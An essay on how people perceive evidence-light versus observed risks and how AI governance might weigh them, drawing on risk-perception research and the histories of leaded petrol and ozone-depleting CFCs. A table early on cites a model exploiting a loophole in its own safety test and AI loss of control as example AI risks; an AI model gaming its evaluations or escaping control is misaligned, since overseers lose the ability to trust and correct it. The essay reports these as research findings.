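# Evidence-light and observed risks: how societies react to them and how AI governance should weigh them

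## Two kinds of risk and why reactions to them do not follow the evidence

Risk perception is people's judgement of how dangerous something is. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, largely because it so often doesn't match the number of deaths and injuries. The usual example, given in Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, is that people tend to fear a plane crash more than heart disease, although heart disease kills hundreds of thousands more people, one at a time and in different places.

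Readers can check that comparison against both death tolls, but a new technology may not have caused any recorded deaths. A government then has to weigh a danger supported only by argument against dangers that already have victims, with one budget and one legislative calendar for both. Governments now face this problem with several risks from artificial intelligence (AI).

An evidence-light risk is a possible harm that rests on theory, analogy, forecasts or laboratory tests, with few or no recorded cases. An observed risk is a harm with recorded cases, even if people still dispute its size or cause. "Evidence-light" describes only the state of the evidence, so an evidence-light risk may still be large, and the people who warn of it may be right. Any observed risk that somebody predicted was evidence-light when they predicted it.

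### A scale of evidence

The two kinds of risk are the ends of a scale, and most of the risks people argue about fall between them. The AI examples below come mainly from the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

| Step | What people have to go on | An AI risk at that step |
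|---|---|---|
| Theory | An argument about how harm could come about | Loss of control: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it |
| Analogy | A similar case elsewhere | Lasting mass unemployment, which economists argue about partly from earlier waves of automation |
| Laboratory test | Results under controlled conditions | Help for novices who want to make a biological weapon |
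| Near miss | A real event that could have done serious harm and did not | A model that exploits a loophole in its own safety test, where the evaluators notice |
| Isolated case | Some real cases, without a count | AI-written material that manipulates people's opinions |
| Measured rate | A count of failures or injuries over a known number of uses | False statements by chatbots |

These placements are judgements and can change. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. On biological weapons, several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their laboratory tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice. Cyberattacks already fall at more than one point on the scale, because an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities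 in real software during a competition, and criminal groups and state-linked attackers now use general-purpose AI in their operations.

Very few AI risks have statistics comparable to those for road deaths. Bengio and colleagues describe AI-assisted scams, fraud and fake intimate images as well documented, but they find little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Chatbot errors do have measured rates, but error rates on tests don't measure how often those errors injure people. A rule of acting only on measured rates of harm would therefore exclude most of the AI harms that have already happened, along with the speculative ones.

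Two mistakes are possible. A false alarm is a warning about a hazard that proved absent or negligible, or a measure taken because of one. A missed warning is a true early warning that nobody acted on in time. The choice of whether to act is hard because the two can look exactly alike when the decision is made, and only in hindsight can anyone label them.

Bengio and colleagues call this choice the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm, but, in their words, "acting too early can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions". A premature rule may stay in force even when later evidence counts against it, and it may do harm of its own.

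Even perfectly calm officials who knew exactly what evidence existed would face that dilemma. In practice, several factors besides evidence shape how officials and the public react, and psychologists and sociologists have spent five decades identifying them.

### Dread and the unknown

Engineers and insurers usually define a risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the size of its consequences. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) points out that, on this definition, society should be indifferent between a frequent small harm and a rare large one with the same expected value. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people would count the same as the certain death of one, but hardly anyone judges risks that way.

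In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff et al. (1978) asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. One group ranked the items by risk of death, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Another group did the same for benefits. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable at its present level and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to become.

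The study is best known for its last task, in which participants rated every item on nine seven-point scales. Four of the scales covered whether the risk is voluntary, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well the people exposed know the risk, and how well scientists know it. The other five covered whether skill or care can avert the risk, whether it is new or old, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, whether people have learned to live with it or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

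Many of these ratings rose and fell together across the 30 items. Factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces correlated ratings with a few underlying dimensions, reduced the nine scales to two. The group called one of them dread risk. Hazards that score high on it are catastrophic, probably fatal and frightening on a gut level, and in later studies also uncontrollable. Hazards that score high on the other, unknown risk, are new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. Paul Slovic's review *Perception of risk* (1987) brought this approach, the psychometric model, to a wide scientific readership.

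Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale for undesirable characteristics. *Rating the Risks*, a follow-up study, added students, members of the Active Club and a panel of experts. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30, the Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky than any lay group did. The experts' scores closely tracked the best estimates of annual deaths, while the lay scores tracked them only moderately.

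Lay people's judgements reflected concern about rare disasters, not just ignorance of the numbers. Asked in effect about a disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 deaths or more. The official Reactor Safety Study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year with 100 reactors running. The respondents therefore disagreed with the engineers about how bad a disaster could be. Kasperson and colleagues argue more generally that some lay judgements conflict with formal reasoning, while others reflect legitimate concerns that the technical definition of risk leaves out.

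Dread tends to raise concern about a possible catastrophe however thin the evidence is, and its absence tends to lower concern about familiar harms that kill people one at a time. Several scales in the unknown factor (newness, knowledge among the exposed, knowledge in science) describe how much evidence exists, so a shortage of evidence can itself make a hazard feel more threatening. This effect is probably weaker than that of dread. The League members' and students' risk scores could be predicted almost perfectly from their ratings of dread and lethality and their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, without their ratings of novelty.

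Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the 1978 study almost unchanged with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The order of perceived risks had changed little in 35 years (a rank correlation of 0.83), the same two factors reappeared, and dread had gained influence. Nuclear power scored 5.97 out of 7 for catastrophic potential and 5.28 for dread, while X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, scored 2.01 and 2.49.

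The 1978 result that matters most to a regulator did not replicate in 2013. In the original study, the riskier people thought an activity was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. The 2013 participants ranked handguns as the riskiest item but, on average, found the current risk about acceptable. The sample was small and the participants differed from the original Oregon ones, so the change may not be real. Still, it is a reason not to treat a high score for perceived risk as a demand for action.

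Other replications also suggest that the core of the dread factor is solid, but that the two-factor model is somewhat less so. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, gave 382 people a revised list that included newer worries such as fake news on the internet. They confirmed the two factors, dread and the unknown, when they averaged the ratings across participants, but found only modest support for them within individuals. The factors may therefore describe how hazards differ better than they describe how any one person thinks. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) covers American perceptions of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophe, dread and fatality grouped together in all four cases, but lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor in two of them.

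People tend to judge a technology they like as both useful and safe, and one they dislike as useless and dangerous, although useful things need not be safe. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, because the judgement follows a general feeling about the thing. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) replicated the standard experiment in two well-powered studies, and Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found a very strong inverse relation between perceived risks and benefits when the same people rated both. The effect can raise or lower perceived risk, and it lowers it for products that people enjoy using, whatever their incident record.

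### Reading about a danger and living with it

People learn about most evidence-light risks by reading or hearing about them, and about many observed risks by living alongside them, usually unharmed. These two ways of learning lead to different choices even when the odds are identical.

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) demonstrated this with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa and six simple gambles. Half the students read the outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons. Each press drew one random outcome from a hidden gamble, and the students could press as often as they liked before choosing one gamble to play for real money.

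One of the six gambles resembles the choice between paying for a precaution and running a small risk of disaster:

- Option A: lose 3 points for certain.
- Option B: lose 32 points with probability 0.1, and otherwise lose nothing.

B carries a 10% chance of losing 32 points, so its expected loss is 0.1 × 32 = 3.2 points, which makes A slightly better. A was chosen by 64% of the students who read the odds but only 28% of those who sampled.

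Small samples explain much of the difference. Students typically drew about seven times from each option. The chance that seven draws from B contain no loss is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, and a student with that sample would see B as risk-free. There is about a 37% chance of exactly one loss, in which case B appears to lose 32 ÷ 7, or about 4.6 points a draw, which is worse than its true average. In the remaining 15% of cases, the loss turns up at least twice and B looks far worse than it is.

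The students' choices followed the outcomes they had sampled. Of the 25 students who sampled this gamble, twelve drew the big loss less often than its true odds implied, and all twelve chose B. The other thirteen drew it at least as often as expected, and six of them chose B. Recent draws also counted for more than early ones, and a rare event is unlikely to be among the recent draws. Across the gambles, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%.

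Across the six gambles, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. Every difference went in the predicted direction, and five of the six were statistically significant. Prospect theory, the leading psychological account of choice under risk, predicts that people will choose as if a rare event had more weight than its probability warrants. Readers did this, but samplers chose as if the rare event had less weight than its probability warranted.

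Many later experiments have reproduced this gap between description and experience, but its cause is disputed. Some critics attribute it to sampling error alone, arguing that people correctly weigh what they saw but saw too little. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events even beyond sampling error. Publishing statistics pooled from everybody's experience should correct the complacency if sampling error is the only cause, but it will not be enough if people also discount rare events that they know about.

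Hertwig and colleagues give vaccination as an example from outside the laboratory. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. The doctor knows the same figure but has also seen years of patients who had no such reaction, so the two may disagree in good faith. The same reasoning applies to industries. A plant with a 1% chance of disaster each year has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and its managers will feel that those years have shown the plant to be safe.

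So people tend to overestimate a rare danger when they read a description of it and underestimate it when their own experience has been uneventful. The effect of description may not fully apply to evidence-light risks, because the students who read about the gambles were given exact probabilities, and a warning about a new technology rarely comes with a probability that anyone trusts.

### Probability neglect

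Probability neglect is more extreme than overweighting a small probability, because people react to how bad an outcome would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named the idea in a 2002 article on emotions, worst cases and law.

His best evidence came from an experiment in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked some participants how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss of 20 dollars. The median answer was 1 dollar when the chance of the loss was 1%, and 18 dollars when it was 99%. For other participants, who were asked about a possible electric shock, the medians were 7 dollars and 10 dollars, an increase of less than half for a shock that was 99 times as likely.

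This insensitivity to probability pushes people towards alarm when an outcome is vivid and improbable. It can also make them indifferent to a likely but dull harm, since a rise in its probability adds little feeling. The evidence is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. Many Labs 2, a large 2018 replication project, repeated a companion experiment from the same paper, in which people chose between cash and a kiss from a film star, and did not find the original effect. It remains plausible that emotion blunts sensitivity to probability in some choices, but the effect may vary in strength and may not occur for every frightening topic.

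### How groups and institutions amplify or mute a risk

Participants in laboratory studies judge risks alone, but outside the laboratory people hear about hazards from one another and from institutions. Kasperson and colleagues describe this process with a metaphor from communications engineering. A risk event, such as an accident or a report of contamination, gives off signals that pass through "amplification stations", which include scientists, regulators, news media, activist groups and circles of friends. Each station filters and interprets the signals, attaches values to them and sends out a stronger or weaker message. The public's response then affects sales, property values, insurance costs and law, and these effects can far exceed the direct damage. Their leading example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which probably killed nobody but burdened the entire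 nuclear industry.

The same process can mute public concern about a risk. Kasperson and colleagues list indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt and the carcinogenic aflatoxins in peanut butter as well-documented hazards that drew little public interest. They consider some muting indispensable because nobody could function while attending to every danger, but it leads people to underrate observed risks and do nothing about them.

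Filtering can begin with the scientists themselves. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. Because the public was worried about contaminated food and groundwater, the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were another significant source. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about food and water from the outset but not about exposure through the air, and could leave it out without distorting what they had been told.

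Social amplification was proposed as a "fledgling conceptual framework", and its originators left it to later tests to show whether it could predict which hazards would set off a public reaction. It organises case histories well, but it is loose enough to fit nearly any outcome once the outcome is known, so there is hardly anything to replicate.

Timur Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein proposed a more specific mechanism in 1999, the availability cascade. It begins with the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When an incident gets coverage, people who know little about the hazard take other people's concern as a sign of danger and become concerned themselves. People who privately doubt the danger keep quiet, because doubt about a threat to children or to a town's water looks callous. As the talk grows, examples come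 to mind more easily and repetition makes the belief seem more plausible, even though there is no new evidence. Kuran and Sunstein also described "availability entrepreneurs", activists or firms that start such cascades on purpose.

A cascade usually increases alarm, though the same social pressures can suppress concern about a real hazard that respectable people do not mention. Ample experimental evidence supports one part of the cascade, the availability heuristic. The evidence for the whole cascade comes from cases that scholars picked after the event, such as the panic over buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State, and nobody can rerun such a case without the publicity. Fox-Glassman and Weber offer a small hint that publicity affects how people judge risks. Their participants rated light aviation, handguns, skiing and mountain climbing as much more catastrophic than the 1978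 participants had, and the survey took place soon after an airliner crash in San Francisco, a mass shooting in Florida and two widely reported avalanches. The link is plausible, but they drew it only after seeing the ratings.

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that the public is made up of several groups, each of which fears the dangers that fit its idea of how people should live together. Explanations based on cascades instead treat the public as a single group. Egalitarians, who distrust big companies, readily accept warnings about pollution and nuclear power. Individualists dismiss the same warnings as an excuse for regulation. People who value order and rank trust official experts and worry more about disobedience and crime. On this view, evidence can stop influencing people altogether, because each side sees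 it as a tactic of the other.

Cultural theory therefore predicts that the same warning can alarm one audience and make another more resistant to it. In surveys, the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that questionnaires on these worldviews explained little of the variation in perceived risk, perhaps a tenth or less. Researchers have found stronger effects for subjects that political parties already fight over, such as guns and climate change. Worldview may therefore predict little about how people react to a new technology until parties take sides on it.

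Some groups deliberately try to shape public opinion about risk. Kasperson and colleagues observe that because scientific evidence carries authority, competing groups put great effort into convincing officials that their own risk assessment is the sound one. A firm that sells a harmful product gains from doubt. It can demand measured rates of harm when the only evidence is laboratory tests and isolated cases, and pay for research that focuses on the uncertainties, as the lead industry did for decades. Other groups gain from alarm, such as a campaign that needs donors, a company that sells protection, or a firm whose rivals would bear the cost of a new rule. The evidence for these practices comes from archives and court files rather than experiments. Historians know far more about manufactured doubt than about manufactured alarm, partly because lawsuits forced companies to open their records,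 so the sources are a poor guide to how common each practice is.

### What surveys of AI have measured so far

Researchers have begun to apply these tools to AI, and the results partly differ from those for nuclear power. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (2024) compares how the general public and academic AI experts rate AI. Risk had about half the weight of benefit in the public's overall judgement of AI's value, and about a third in the experts' judgement. Lay people were more cautious than experts, as they had been about nuclear power, but they still gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks.

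The AI survey also resembles the nuclear studies less than it seems to. In the 1970s, experts' risk scores followed death statistics, which provided a baseline for comparing the public's scores. AI has no comparable statistics. A gap between experts and the public here is a difference in how people weigh hopes and fears, and the survey does not show whose weighting is better. AI experts have more experience with the systems than other people do, and they have chosen to work on them. Either fact could lower their sense of danger, given the evidence that people see less risk in things they like and in things they have experienced without incident.

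*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that the value people assign to AI follows the risk and benefit they see in it, not how likely they think the developments are. This is consistent with people judging AI by the consequences they imagine, but it does not show that they are wrongly neglecting probability. A person can reasonably think a development would be terrible and also unlikely, and the likelihood of a development is separate from the likelihood that it would cause harm if it happened.

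The role of trust is less clear. Influential earlier research found that people rely on their trust in the authorities' competence only when they feel they know little about a hazard. If so, trust would matter especially for something as opaque as AI. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues tried to replicate this finding with 1,070 participants and 33 societal risks, and preregistered the study by fixing their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Their results contradicted the original finding.

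An experiment that the University of Zurich reported in 2025 found that talk of extinction from AI did not reduce concern about harms that are already happening, as some feared it would because attention is limited. The other available research describes perceptions only at single points in time. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for specific tasks, identifies familiarity, trust and privacy as the main influences on how risky people think such systems are. Most of the studies it reviews are in health, consumer behaviour and finance. It also identifies a shortage of systematic research on how people form these perceptions.

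## Leaded petrol and ozone-depleting gases

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, helped create two of the most widely used chemical products of the twentieth century. In 1921 he found that tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, the uneven burning of fuel that wastes power and damages engines. In 1928 he and his colleagues made a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) for refrigerators, which until then had run on toxic or flammable gases that sometimes leaked and killed people.

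Leaded petrol killed factory workers within two years of its first sale, yet some drivers could buy it until 2021. By contrast, the US government banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978 on the basis of a prediction, before anyone had measured damage to the ozone layer or recorded an injury from it.

### The refinery deaths and the conference of 1925

Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In late 1922, the US Surgeon General asked the companies involved whether lead in exhaust would endanger the public. Midgley replied that they had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data. The first leaded petrol went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, two months later.

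In October 1924, men who handled concentrated tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Of the 49 men on the process, five died and about 35 others had serious symptoms. Workers also died at plants run by General Motors and the chemical company DuPont. Newspapers called the product "loony gas", and New York City and several other places banned it. Midgley had taken time off to recover from lead poisoning the year before, but he washed his hands in the liquid in front of reporters to show it was safe.

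The public debate treated two risks as one. Documented deaths made the danger to workers an observed risk. The danger to the public, who would breathe exhaust for decades, was evidence-light because it was inferred from lead's effects at higher doses. The companies admitted the danger to workers and promised better ventilation. To answer concerns about the public, they cited a US Bureau of Mines study in which exhaust had not harmed animals. General Motors had paid for that study under an agreement that gave the industry a say over what the bureau published.

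The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington in May 1925, and the manufacturer suspended sales. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly every car would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Frank Howard, who represented the Ethyl Corporation, a joint venture of General Motors and Standard Oil, called the additive a "gift of God" and argued that a fear was not reason enough for the country to give it up.

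A committee of experts then had about seven months to reach a conclusion. It examined 252 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for banning leaded petrol. Sales resumed that year.

A study of 252 people was too small to settle the question. Even if the examiners had found no cases of poisoning, they could not have ruled out a true rate of 1.2% by the usual standard, because at that rate they would still have had about a 5% chance of finding none (0.988²⁵² ≈ 0.05). In a country of about 115 million people, that rate would have meant well over a million cases. The study also covered only adults, over a short period, and looked for the symptoms of acute poisoning.

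The committee knew much of this. It warned in its report that wider use over a longer time might produce conditions very different from those it had studied, and it asked for continued research at public expense. The Public Health Service did not do this research. In 1959 the industry asked for permission to add more lead to each gallon. The service's advisers agreed, but regretted that they lacked the studies the committee had requested 33 years earlier.

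### The Kehoe rule

Industry did the research instead. Robert Kehoe, a physician and Ethyl's medical director, led it from a laboratory he ran at the University of Cincinnati, which Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont supported. At the 1925 conference he said the industry would abandon leaded petrol if anyone could show it was actually dangerous, but that it should stay on sale until then. Historians call this position the Kehoe rule or the Kehoe paradigm.

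Kehoe's position resembles a conditional commitment, which is a promise to take a specific measure if a specific finding emerges. But Kehoe never specified what finding would count, and his laboratory produced most of the data for about four decades. Critics had to prove harm with little money, and the people best placed to look for it worked for the seller.

Kehoe was a careful experimenter. He found lead in nearly everyone he tested, including villagers in rural Mexico who rarely saw a car. He fed volunteers measured doses of lead and found that they excreted most of it. He concluded that some lead in the body is natural, that people can cope with it, and that it does no harm below a threshold of about 0.8 parts per million in the blood. Ordinary Americans had roughly 0.2, which looked comfortably safe.

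The geochemist Clair Patterson found the flaw by accident. He was measuring the age of the Earth from traces of lead in meteorites, but contamination from the air, the water and his own equipment kept ruining his results. He had to build an ultra-clean laboratory, which also let him measure how much lead the environment had contained before industry. In a 1965 paper he calculated that the natural level in human blood was about 0.002 parts per million, and that the average American had about 100 times as much. Kehoe had shown that his subjects were typical and taken this to mean that they were unharmed, but he had no unpolluted people to compare them with.

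Patterson and his colleagues then dated layers of Greenland ice and found that lead in the snow had increased about 200-fold since antiquity, most steeply after 1940. Because of his conclusions, an oil-industry body that had funded his work withdrew its support, and the National Research Council left him off its 1971 panel on lead in the air. His results removed the main reason for assuming that the added lead was not making people ill, though they did not prove that it was.

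The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is a collection of case histories. In its preface, the agency's director wrote that misplaced certainty about the absence of harm had helped to delay action in most of the cases. He considered a lack of political will even more important than a lack of trusted information. Leaded petrol fits both observations. The second volume (2013) added it to the collection as one of the "widely accepted tragedies".

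### Ethyl, benzene and the amount of proof a regulator needs

The first large cut in leaded petrol in the United States happened in large part because lead ruins catalytic converters, which car makers planned to use to meet new smog limits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), founded in 1970, therefore required many stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974. The rule protected the converters, and older cars could still burn leaded fuel.

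A separate 1973 rule, based on health, required refiners to reduce the average lead content of their petrol in steps, to 0.5 grams per gallon by 1979. The Clean Air Act let the EPA control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare", and the Ethyl Corporation, DuPont and other companies sued over the meaning of those words.

The EPA could not isolate the harm from petrol because people also took in lead from paint, food and water, and nobody could show that exhaust had caused a particular patient's illness. The agency argued instead that many city children already had worrying amounts of lead in their blood, that petrol was the main source of lead in the air and in street dust, and that it was the source the government could most easily reduce. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975) reports that in January 1975 a panel of three judges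 found this argument too weak and struck down the rule as arbitrary.

The full D.C. Circuit appeals court reversed the panel by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge J. Skelly Wright began his majority opinion by describing agencies that must judge unprecedented changes to the environment, sometimes with "little or no evidence at all". He reasoned that endangering someone means putting them at risk, so a law against endangerment does not require proof that anyone has been hurt. The court held that regulation under such a law should "precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm".

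Wright also explained how much risk justifies a rule. Like the engineers' definition of risk, his test combined probability with severity, so a small chance of grave harm could be enough, as could a large chance of modest harm. The agency could not act on a hunch, but it could draw on suspected relationships, trends and projections from imperfect data if it explained its reasoning and the risk was significant.

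Four judges disagreed. Wilkey, who had written the panel's decision, dissented with two colleagues, and the fourth judge wrote separately. They mainly objected that the EPA had never shown how much petrol itself added to the lead in people's bodies. A legal comment in the Environmental Law Reporter took the close vote and the length of the opinions as signs that judges still found it hard to review decisions about the future. Such decisions are hard to review because a court can check whether an agency has misread a study much more easily than whether its judgement about an uncertain future is sensible.

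Four years later the Supreme Court asked for more evidence in a case about benzene, a solvent and a component of petrol. Doctors had found leukaemia among workers who breathed a lot of it. The federal workplace safety agency had lowered the legal limit from 10 parts per million to 1, although it had hardly any evidence about exposures below 10. It assumed that carcinogens have no safe level and that the limit should be as low as industry could manage. Benzene was an observed risk at high doses and an evidence-light one at low doses.

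The court rejected the new limit in 1980, though no single opinion had a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, held that "safe" does not mean free of all risk. Before tightening the limit, the agency had to show that exposure at the existing level more likely than not posed a significant risk. If chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, he wrote, the risk would clearly be insignificant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant.

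The two decisions conflict less than people often suppose. They interpreted different laws, and Stevens also allowed the agency to act without scientific certainty and to err on the side of protection. In practice, they differ in the threshold for regulating. After 1980 a workplace regulator usually had to quantify the risk, which is feasible for a chemical that has already caused counted deaths at high doses but very hard for a danger that has caused none. The agency did the calculations for benzene and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. Critics blame the seven-year delay on the demand for numbers. Defenders reply that, without an estimate of its benefit, a rule could just as easily have imposed large costs for nothing.

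### What happened when the lead came out

Some of the strongest evidence against leaded petrol appeared only after the government had begun to remove it. In 1979 Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, published a study of schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. Blood tests mainly reveal recent exposure, so he and his colleagues collected milk teeth, which store lead for years. They compared 58 children with high lead levels to 100 with low levels, none of whom had symptoms of poisoning. After they adjusted for family background, the high-lead group scored 4.5 points lower on an IQ test. Teachers who did not know the children's lead levels had rated more than 2,000 children in the wider study, and the proportion they described as distractible or disorganised rose steadily with the amount of lead in the children's teeth.

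Psychologists who had worked with the lead industry attacked the analysis and later accused Needleman of misconduct. Investigations found errors in his description of the methods but no misconduct, and later studies in several countries also linked low-level lead exposure to lower IQ. Parents can't notice a loss of four points in their own child because they don't know what the score would otherwise have been. Researchers can detect the loss only by comparing groups, so nobody could have counted the affected children as newspapers had counted the dead at Bayway.

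The phase-down also served as a nationwide experiment, because a national health survey happened to be taking blood samples between 1976 and 1980. Over those four years, the lead used in petrol fell by about half, and average blood lead fell by 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre. Petrol lead and blood lead moved together, even through seasonal rises and falls. The link was much closer than the industry had admitted in court, and closer than the EPA had expected.

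Small refiners still resisted, challenging in court the limits that the EPA set for them in 1982. Wald wrote the court's opinion in that case. By then the agency could answer the dissenters' question of how much petrol contributed to lead exposure. In 1985 it ordered a further cut of about 90%, to 0.1 grams per gallon, and in 1996 leaded petrol was banned completely for road vehicles. By the survey of 1988 to 1991, average blood lead had fallen to 2.8 micrograms, 78% lower than in the late 1970s. Petrol does not account for the entire fall, because food companies stopped sealing cans with lead solder in the same period.

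Many poorer countries kept leaded petrol for much longer. More than 100 countries still sold leaded petrol when the UN Environment Programme began a campaign against it in 2002. Algeria was the last, and its filling stations ran out of it in July 2021, almost a century after Henderson's prediction. Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel in some countries.

Removing lead from petrol introduced another hazard. In the 1980s and 1990s American refiners replaced lead largely with methyl tertiary-butyl ether (MTBE), which was cheap and reduced smog. By the end of the 1990s it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks into groundwater. In *MTBE*, McGarity identifies five points at which the EPA or Congress could have prevented or greatly reduced the damage. Even when a known poison needs to be removed urgently, its replacement still needs to be examined.

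### A prediction about spray cans

Unlike lead, CFCs seemed safe. They don't burn, are barely toxic, and react with almost nothing. Midgley introduced the new refrigerant to chemists in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in spray cans, foams and air conditioners.

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* that found a danger in this very stability. Rain does not wash CFCs out of the air and nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they drift upwards for years. In the stratosphere, ultraviolet light finally splits them and releases chlorine atoms, which attack ozone, the gas that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The reaction has two steps:

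- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reactions release the chlorine atom again at the end, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. This is how a trace gas could affect the whole ozone layer. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. Because CFCs last for decades or longer, the damage would continue long after production stopped.

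DuPont, the largest producer, called for more research. In newspaper advertisements it promised to stop making the compounds if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone. Kehoe had made much the same promise, but this time universities and government laboratories, which did not depend on the producers, could check each step.

James Lovelock, a British scientist, had already detected CFCs over the Atlantic, in amounts that suggested almost everything ever released was still in the air. Instruments carried into the stratosphere by balloon soon found that CFCs thinned out with height, as the theory required, and in 1976 researchers detected chlorine monoxide (ClO), the product of the first reaction. That year the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued releases would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer, with a wide margin of error. It judged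 restrictions almost certainly necessary but recommended waiting up to two years for better measurements.

In March 1978 US agencies issued a final ban on CFCs in nearly all spray cans. Scientists had not yet detected a global loss of ozone, and natural variation would have hidden a loss as small as the theory predicted for that date. But the ban cost little, because many buyers had already given up sprays, hydrocarbon propellants were cheaper than CFCs, and manufacturers could keep using CFCs in medical inhalers. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps.

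This early action left CFCs in refrigerators, foams and solvents unrestricted, and most other large producing countries did not copy the US ban. The Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss rose to 16.5% in 1979, then fell to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and between 2% and 4% in 1984 as chemists revised the reaction rates. By then, DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes, and CFC sales were growing again. A reader of the 1984 estimate could reasonably have concluded that the alarm had been exaggerated.

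### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey announced that they had found a hole in the ozone layer (Global Issues, *Ozone layer recovery is on track, due to success of Montreal Protocol*, 2023). October ozone levels at their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. The loss was far worse than any forecast and in an unexpected place. Molina and Rowland had predicted a gradual, worldwide loss high in the stratosphere.

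The models lacked a reaction that takes place on ice. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air, in which thin clouds form. Chlorine compounds that are harmless elsewhere react on the cloud particles to produce forms that destroy ozone as soon as the spring sun returns. Some scientists had proposed this by 1986, but others attributed the hole to the winds or the solar cycle. Aircraft flew into the hole in August and September 1987 to test these explanations. Their instruments recorded ozone falling sharply wherever chlorine monoxide rose.

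Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, two weeks before the researchers announced that result. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, gave poorer countries ten more years, and restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately disregarded the unexplained hole and relied on the general theory. Others doubt that anyone could have ignored the hole, since it had made ozone depletion front-page news.

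Halving CFC use would not have saved the ozone layer, because chlorine would have kept building up, only more slowly. The treaty worked because its members agreed to review the science regularly and adjust the limits to match. In March 1988 an international panel reported measurable ozone losses outside Antarctica too, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Treaty members agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and two years later they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. The fund is still running, and the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029.

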